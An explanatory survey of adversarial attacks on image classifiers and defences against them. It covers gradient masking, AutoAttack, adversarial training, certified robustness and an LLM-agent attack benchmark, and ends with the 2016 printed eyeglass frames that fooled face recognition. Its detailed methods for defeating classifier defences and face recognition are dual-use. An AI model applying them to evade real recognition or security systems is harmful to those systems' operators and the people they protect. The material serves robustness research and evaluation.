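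Carlini and Wagner chose their attack's loss function, f, after comparing seven candidates. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had mostly used, performed worst, and the best candidate needed changes about a third as large. On ImageNet, their L-infinity attack could give a photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Changes that small can disappear when a program rounds pixel values to whole numbers, so Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting a success and repaired the attack if rounding had made it fail.

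Carlini and Wagner then tested defensive distillation, a promising defence at the time. It trains a second network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, dividing the raw scores by a "temperature" during training but not in use. In earlier tests, it had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of images. The defence raised the average L2 change they needed from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10 pictures, making the attack only a little harder.

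The earlier attacks had failed because of rounding. At a temperature of 100, the network learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. If the correct category would normally lead another by 10, it now leads by 1,000, and the other category's share is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so the attack stops changing the image even though adversarial examples are close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. Dividing the raw scores by 100 before computing the loss made the 2013 attack work again. The same change did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

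The 0.5% figure was therefore due to a fault in the attacks. The attack that showed this is now one of several options, but testers still have to find out why an attack fails.

### AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks

For several years, people who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves, with PGD settings they chose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) argued that this made published figures hard to trust. PGD's fixed step size worked poorly on some networks, cross-entropy loss could produce vanishing gradients, and most papers tried only one kind of attack. Even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines sometimes made mistakes.

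Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every network:

- A version of PGD with cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.
- The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong categories in turn.
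- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses into another category, again for nine wrong categories.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The loss in the second attack is designed to avoid the rounding problem. In its simplest form it is

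(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y} − Z_y) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying every raw score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't hide its weaknesses by inflating its scores.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks whose outputs involved no randomness. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the network's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD.

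No single attack would have been enough to test every defence. One CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% still classified 89.48% of pictures correctly under the cross-entropy attack, but none under the second attack. On another defence, FAB caused no additional errors, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture did not hold for PGD in general, but it held fairly well for their own type of network, where AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

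Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack as the standard test for RobustBench, largely because it needs no tuning and gives comparable results. They exclude networks for which it is likely to be misleading, such as those with zero gradients or random elements. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable. Designers can fit their defences to a fixed test, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network. Croce and Hein themselves called AutoAttack a minimum test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool.

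### What still goes wrong when attacks use gradients

The rounding problem that Carlini and Wagner found still causes errors. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy appeared to be 79.12%, but was only 39.77% when measured with AutoAttack.

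While an attack is failing, the gradient of cross-entropy is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct category. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks until rounding error swamps it. Yu and colleagues rescale the raw scores before every step according to the gap between the top two, using a factor calculated to minimize rounding error relative to the gradient. With this change, the same 100 steps gave 40.12%. On one of the strongest networks they compared, the rescaled attack came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack, which needs at least 4,900 steps.

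Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, though. For another CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called MMA, the rescaled attack still left accuracy at 47.05%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%. Croce and Hein's results suggest that the direction that looks best at first may lead towards a category the attack can't reach within the budget. On a network trained with the same method, accuracy was 50.26% when their attack accepted any wrong category, but 41.74% when it aimed at nine specific ones in turn.

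*Auto-ART* (2026) reviews more recent cases. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Other defences clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Tests of these defences have overstated their robustness, either because the attack computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly or because the testers ran a random cleaning process only once.

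An attack that runs smoothly does not prove that its result is reliable. Durgule recorded every step of projected gradient descent (PGD) on 3,000 clothing pictures per network. Hardened networks with clearly different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradients from step to step. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. The study used one small network design, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

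### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who relies on transfer needs a substitute model. The attacker can send pictures to the target, record its outputs, and train a network to reproduce them, or download a public network that does a similar job.

Transferred attacks work much less well against a hardened target. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy when they ran 7 steps of PGD on the network itself. It had 64.2% accuracy on pictures made by attacking a separate copy trained in the same way, and 86.0% on pictures made by attacking a substitute trained only on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%.

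Most image classifiers have not been hardened against adversarial examples, and an attack's success against them depends heavily on how the substitute network was trained. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one network and tested them on four others with different designs. The perturbation limit was 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. On average, the targets misclassified 44.0% of the pictures made with an ordinary substitute and 76.0% of those made with an adversarially trained one. Both figures include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without the attack.

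On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the order reversed. An ordinary substitute produced an error rate of 83.9% on ordinary targets, while two adversarially trained substitutes produced 29.1% and 24.9%. An adversarially trained network is therefore not always the better substitute, and a result from one dataset may not hold for another.

Jiang and Chen also found that a common way of improving transfer can reduce it. Many attacks randomly shrink and pad the picture before each step, so that the change doesn't depend too closely on one network. On ImageNet, this raised the ordinary substitute's figure from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the hardened one's from 76.0% to 65.7%. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that averaging over random sizes helps when gradients are noisy but mostly distorts the cleaner gradients of a hardened network. A tester who leaves the resizing on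 with a hardened substitute will overrate the target's robustness.

### Asking the model again and again

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from a service's scores is to raise one pixel value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the losses:

gradient for pixel i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ means a change to pixel value i alone. This takes two queries per value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would cost 122,880. Attackers can save queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions and combining the results, which gives a rougher estimate of the gradient.

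Square Attack does not estimate the gradient. In Croce and Hein's tests on the network from Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy from 87.14% to 53.10% with 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack, which combines Square Attack with three attacks that use gradients, reduced accuracy to 44.04%. The network would therefore have classified about nine more images in a hundred correctly if its parameters had been hidden. On handwritten digits, Square Attack was often the strongest of the four attacks.

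Croce and colleagues note that RayS, an advanced attack that uses only the classifier's predicted category, tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the figures in the defences' original papers.

In these tests, the researchers ran the networks themselves, so they could send as many queries as they liked. The operator of a commercial service can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. The eyeglass-frame researchers queried one commercial service, the face recognition system Face++, in 2016.

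### Do larger models and more data help?

Image classifiers have grown considerably since 2013, which might have made them harder to attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so part of the 3.2-point difference may be due to size.

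Data quality also seemed to matter. Attacks on DINOv2-G, the most robust model, succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many images were slightly less robust.

These attacks were much weaker than PGD because they didn't use a model's gradients or scores to find its weak points. Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with geometric patterns, added objects, and used blurred or artistic versions, with no limit on the size of the change. Six people shown one kind of patterned picture still recognised more than 93% at every difficulty level. The results show that larger models are better at recognising unusual pictures, but not that they better withstand an attacker who searches for errors.

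There is less evidence on whether size alone helps against such a search. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks with ordinary training resisted the single-step attack better, especially at small budgets, but that attack is a weak test. The modern networks in Jiang and Chen's study did poorly on a harder one. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, all designed in the 2020s, misclassified 82.3%, 68.6% and 66.9% of the pictures made on the hardened substitute, although the attack used neither their parameters nor their outputs.

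## Experiments that test defences for image classifiers

Most defences for image classifiers work in one of four ways. Adversarial training includes attacked pictures in the network's training data. Purification cleans each picture before classification, and detection rejects pictures that seem altered. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Many purifiers, detectors and other quick fixes looked strong until someone tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

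### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the training pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues instead used the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y, θ) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the training loop was:

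1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Start from a random point within each picture's budget and run 7 steps of PGD against the current network, moving each pixel value by 2 out of 255 per step.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their correct labels, and adjust the parameters to lower it.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Every adjustment changes the network, so the attack has to run again for every batch. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per batch, while this method needs seven for the attack and one for the parameters, or about eight times as much computation. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps, which takes about 41 times as much computation as ordinary training.

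Step 3 might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the parameters also changes which attack is worst. By Danskin's theorem, it does lower that loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in practice.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained against the single-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget learned to handle that method's narrow range of examples and had no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD put every picture in the same category, though ordinary training could make them accurate. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary that separates the pictures under every permitted change is more complicated than one that separates only the originals.

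Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Handwritten digits were much easier, and the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% correctly when they were unaltered and 89.3% under the strongest attack, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

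Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the attack used in training may miss the most damaging change to an image, so training reduces a loss that can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016. It had seemed to work only because rounding wiped out the gradients that earlier attacks needed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the methods similarly made gradients useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks defeated six of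 these completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set for attackers.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of on/off switches | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% |
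| Input transformations | Alters or rebuilds the picture, for example from patches of clean pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the picture by random amounts | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The image collections and budgets differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

Thermometer encoding was designed to break the linearity of neural networks, on the theory that they are vulnerable because they are too linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. In a ten-bit version, bit k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh bit to 1. A graph of any bit against the pixel value is therefore flat except for one jump. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and doesn't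 exist at the jump, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Adversarial examples still exist. If pixel values are evenly spread, a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, is enough to move more than half of them across a threshold.

The designers knew that ordinary gradients would fail, so they built a special attack on the switches, which left the network with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found a simpler way. They kept the real switches when computing the network's answer, but when computing the gradient they replaced each switch with a ramp:

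min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1).

The ramp is flat below the threshold and has a slope of 1 above it. For a pixel value of 0.66, the slope is 1 for switches 1 to 6 and 0 for the other four, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the loss gradients for the first six switches. With invented gradients of +0.4, −0.1, +0.2, 0, −0.1 and +0.1, the sum would be +0.5, and the attacker would raise the pixel value. The estimate is approximate, but it is right often enough to produce an adversarial example after many steps.

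This attack cut accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, so the encoding gave no measurable protection. The version with adversarial training fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Its designers had trained it only on adversarial examples from their own weak attack.

There had been a clue in the designers' results. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can always use transferred examples too, so a white-box attack that does worse than transfer must be a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list several other warning signs:

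- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit. An attacker with no limit could turn every picture into the same grey square, so any classifier should fail.

Defences that relied on randomness needed a different attack. When a defence randomly resizes the image, a gradient computed for one size is of little use for the next. The designers of this defence had considered an attack that covered many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples at each step, and accuracy fell to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

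Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the other two defences, both of which were forms of adversarial training. The method from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. At half that perturbation budget, the other method kept only about 15%, compared with over 70% for the Mądry network.

Designers then began to run their own adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Designers have to show that no attack can succeed, and a single successful attack is enough to prove them wrong.

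*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final stage for a network, which classifies a picture by its distance from a typical example of each category. This stage has sudden jumps, as thermometer encoding does, and Wang warns that a naive test would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore attacks several substitute models and also uses AutoAttack. This is a harder test than thermometer encoding originally faced, although Wang still designed both the defence and the test.

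### Purification and detection

PixelDefend, an early purifier, used an image generator to replace each picture with a more probable one within the budget, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable pictures. Its designers thought that computing gradients through the generator's long chain of calculations would be too difficult. But a purifier should leave a picture nearly unchanged, so Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. With g for the purifier and f for the classifier, they used

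gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the cleaned picture g(x).

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes an attack that cut a classifier's accuracy to 9% despite PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean up pictures before they are classified. The paper only partly broke Defense-GAN, which redraws a picture with another kind of generator. Its attack on that defence succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits.

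Many newer purifiers use diffusion models. They add random noise to a picture, which masks much of the attacker's change, and then remove the noise step by step. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, report that attacks on these purifiers don't work if they leave the purifier out when computing the gradient, and that computing the real gradient can exhaust a computer's memory.

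The researchers attacked a substitute, a diffusion purifier called DDIM, because its gradients are easier to compute. They ran PGD through it while averaging over its random noise, then tested the altered pictures on eight other purifiers that they had not queried during the attack. Two of these used simple filters, one used JPEG compression and five used diffusion. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The researchers counted only pictures that every system had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate this figure.

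But all the purifiers were tested with the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. An attacker who didn't know the classifier would probably do worse. Examples made with weak purifiers also transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers, so the choice of substitute purifier matters. Still, one altered picture can work against several purifiers, which is a problem for systems that try to block attacks by picking a purifier at random for each picture.

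A detector is a second classifier that sorts pictures into normal and altered, so an attacker who knows about it can search for a change that fools both. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors. One of the nine methods that Athalye and colleagues examined was also a detector, based on a measure of the distances between a picture and its neighbours. Its designers argued that it was hard to evade, though they did not present it as a defence. The detector missed adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know the detector existed.

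### Automating adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and for many defences only the designers ever attempt one. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether language models can do this work. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers from the previous ten years for image defences with public code. They picked 211 suitable papers and got the code from 46 to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences with simpler code from a teaching course. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its clean accuracy.

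The researchers had the model work in four stages: run the defence, make it possible to compute gradients through it, try a single-step attack, and extend that attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, so most of its failures came before the attack stages. Old software was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

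The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These scores date from July 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so current models would probably break more. A defence that an agent fails to break isn't necessarily robust, because the agent may never have got its code to run.

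### Defences with a proof

A certified defence computes a radius around a picture and proves that no change within it can alter the classifier's answer, so the guarantee also holds against future attacks. The proof shows only that the answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, if a classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong for similar pictures. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are classified correctly and have a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

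Formal verification expresses a trained network as a system of constraints, and a solver then searches for a harmful change to the input. Exact search is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and large networks can require too much computation. Faster verifiers solve a simplified version of the problem and sometimes return "unknown".

Randomised smoothing can be applied to any classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the category that the classifier picks most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The vote can't change for any perturbation with an L2 size below

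R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, which does the most damage when the classifier's boundaries are flat and at right angles to the move. The leading class's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The two probabilities are equal when r = R, so no smaller shift can change the winning class.

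With noise of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. That is more than twice RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't cover the usual L-infinity budget, because the largest changes that budget allows have an L2 size of 1.74. Covering those changes with the same noise would require a probability of about 0.99975 for the leading category.

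The guarantee is also only statistical, because the defender estimates the probabilities by voting. If every noisy copy gets the same answer, it takes about 690 copies to be 99.9% sure that this answer's probability is above 0.99, and about 27,000 to be equally sure that it is above 0.99975. Running the classifier that often for each picture is slow, and noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range also hides detail that the classifier needs.

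Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the voting. A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that its raw scores can change per unit of change in the input. If designers know L, they can turn the lead of the highest score into a certificate. For L2 changes, the answer can't change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.2, the certified radius is 0.8 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.57. Computing it requires running the network only once.

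Most standard networks have a Lipschitz constant, but finding a useful bound on it is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a safe bound that is usually far too high. If each of ten layers could double a change, the bound would be 1,024, and the lead of 0.8 would certify a radius of only 0.0006. Designers therefore build every layer so that it can't enlarge a change, which keeps L at 1 or less however many layers they use. They also train for a large lead between the scores, because the certificate is useless if the lead is tiny, even when L is known. Brau and colleagues describe these networks as the known way to get a guarantee with the least computation, and report that a decade of work has narrowed the gap between them and networks whose robustness is supported only by tests.

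### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench's ranking doesn't compare each model's accuracy with what it might have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% on the same test. AutoAttack still fools the newer model on about one in five of the pictures that it otherwise classifies correctly.

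The table gives averages for all 186 models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of ten. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and with the best ordinary model of any design.

| Collection and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against similar design | Loss against best ordinary model |
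|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

Comparing adversarially trained models with ordinary models of similar design shows how much adversarial training reduces accuracy better than comparing them with the best ordinary models, which often have stronger designs. The estimate is still rough, because Bunzel found figures for exactly the same design for only 90 models and used a related design for another 94. With exact matches alone, the average reduction on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.47 points to 13.96.

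The loss of clean accuracy is smaller for the strongest models but hasn't disappeared. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy, about 13 points below the best ordinary model and 4.6 below the median one. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the smallest loss against the best ordinary model is 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

More computing power may not be enough to make image classifiers robust to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted curves relating robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to model size and the amount and quality of training data. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and better training methods could change the curves.

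Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people's accuracy on attacked pictures would level off near 90%, because some changes within the 8/255 limit alter what a small picture shows. If they are right, that limit is slightly too large for CIFAR-10, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy would sometimes have to disagree with people.

### Robust classifiers and human judgement

Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only for pictures very close to the training pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust classifiers agree with people farther away. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For classifiers f and g and categories A and B, the search minimised

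−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

which is close to zero only if f is almost certain of A and g is almost certain of B.

The search changed the inputs to an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the pictures contained object-like shapes and not just static. It didn't use gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The researchers made 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, such as lion and race car. Sixty participants then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

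On pictures designed to make them disagree with another classifier, the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. The other participants' majority answer matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The design forced the average over the four classifiers to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree and each human answer matches exactly one of them. But one classifier could have done much better than the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices, far more than any of the four matched in the actual experiment.

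Comparing people with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures avoids this problem. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 agreed more with people. The pictures may still be unusually hard for robust classifiers, because the search looked for ones on which such classifiers disagreed. People might have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, because the same kind of search is hard to run against one person's vision.

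## The printed eyeglass frames experiment of 2016

A person in front of a camera can change only their appearance, not the image file, and the lighting, distance and camera then determine the pixel values. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, tested whether adversarial examples could work under that restriction. They printed coloured patterns on photo paper, fixed them to the front of real eyeglasses, and photographed themselves wearing the glasses to see whom a face recognition network would identify them as.

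People had already evaded or fooled face recognition systems with heavy makeup, 3D-printed masks and glasses that shine infrared light at the camera. A bystander can easily notice most of these. The researchers wanted frames that would pass for ordinary eyewear, so that a wearer who was caught could plausibly blame the computer.

### The networks they attacked

The experiment started with a published 39-layer network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Its developers had trained it on about 2.6 million photographs, and it scored 98.95% on a standard face recognition test. It was unsuitable for a physical trial because it had not been trained to recognise the researchers. It would always misidentify them, so "dodging" it would be meaningless.

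Sharif and colleagues therefore built two more networks. They kept the first 37 layers of the celebrity network and trained a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. One network recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other recognised 143, of whom 140 were celebrities and three were authors of the paper. The two networks were 97.43% and 96.75% accurate on photographs held back from training.

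### Why an invisible change can't simply be printed

The researchers began by altering image files, where they could change any pixel of the face. They used gradient descent, as in the laboratory attacks described earlier, on photographs of 20 people the celebrity network was trained to recognize. Every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded. The average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too small to see.

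The researchers then measured how much a pattern's colours changed when it was printed and scanned back in. The average error was 22.9 per pixel (standard deviation 38.22), about 13 times the change made by the attack.

The comparison makes it plausible that printing would destroy an invisible attack, but doesn't prove it, because random errors do far less harm than chosen changes of the same size. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) cites an experiment in which adversarial pictures still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. Faces pose a more basic obstacle, because nobody can recolour their skin pixel by pixel.

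### Large changes in a small area

The solution was to make large changes to a small part of the image. The thick-rimmed frames, which the eyewear industry calls "geek" frames, cover about 6.5% of the 224 by 224 image, or roughly 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels. The attack may use any colour within that area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This perturbation budget is very different from the L-infinity and L2 limits used for image files, and the change is meant to be visible.

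The program starts with frames in one solid colour, such as yellow, and draws them onto a photograph of the attacker. It computes the gradient for the frames' pixels, adjusts their colours, and repeats this for up to 300 steps.

Glasses slip and heads move, so the pattern has to work in more than one exact position. At every step, the program randomly shifts the frames by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and rotates them by up to four degrees. It also searches for one pattern that works on a whole set of photographs of the attacker, because no two photographs of a face are identical.

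### Penalising abrupt colour changes

Cameras do not accurately capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels, and a pattern that looks like static would also attract attention. The researchers discouraged such patterns with a measure called total variation. If rᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pattern at row i and column j, then

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from the one below it and the one to its right. A pixel that matches both adds nothing to the total. One that differs by 0.3 from the pixel below and 0.4 from the pixel to the right adds √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. Areas of nearly uniform colour therefore have a lower total variation than speckled areas of the same size.

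### Penalising colours the printer can't make

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can store. To find out which, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space and photographed it. This gave them more than 10,000 distinct colours, too many to check at every step, so they picked 30 to represent the rest.

Their non-printability score for a pixel is the product of its distances from all 30. Each colour is a point whose red, green and blue coordinates run from 0 to 1. For a pixel of colour q and printable colours p₁ to p₃₀,

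NPS(q) = |q − p₁| × |q − p₂| × … × |q − p₃₀|.

The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Here is the calculation for two possible colours of one pixel, with three invented printable colours instead of 30:

| Printable colour | Distance from pure red (1, 0, 0) | Distance from raspberry (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Brick red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.10 |
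| Pale yellow (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Score (product) | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Raspberry scores much lower because it is close to brick red. A pixel that was exactly brick red would score zero, since one of the distances would be zero.

Because the score multiplies a colour's distances from all 30 printable colours, it mostly penalises extreme colours that are far from nearly the whole palette. A colour 0.6 away from every printable colour would score 0.6³⁰, or about 0.0000002, even though the printer can't make anything close to it. At a distance of 1.1 from each, the score would be about 17. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) credits the score to the 2016 team but gives a different formula, which squares the distance to the nearest printable colour and ignores the others. Under that formula, pure red would score 0.17 and raspberry 0.01.

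It isn't clear how much the non-printability score helps. Komkov and Petiushko left it out when they designed a printed sticker for a hat, because it made no difference in their experiments. But *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) reports that printed frames with less printable colours were less likely to succeed.

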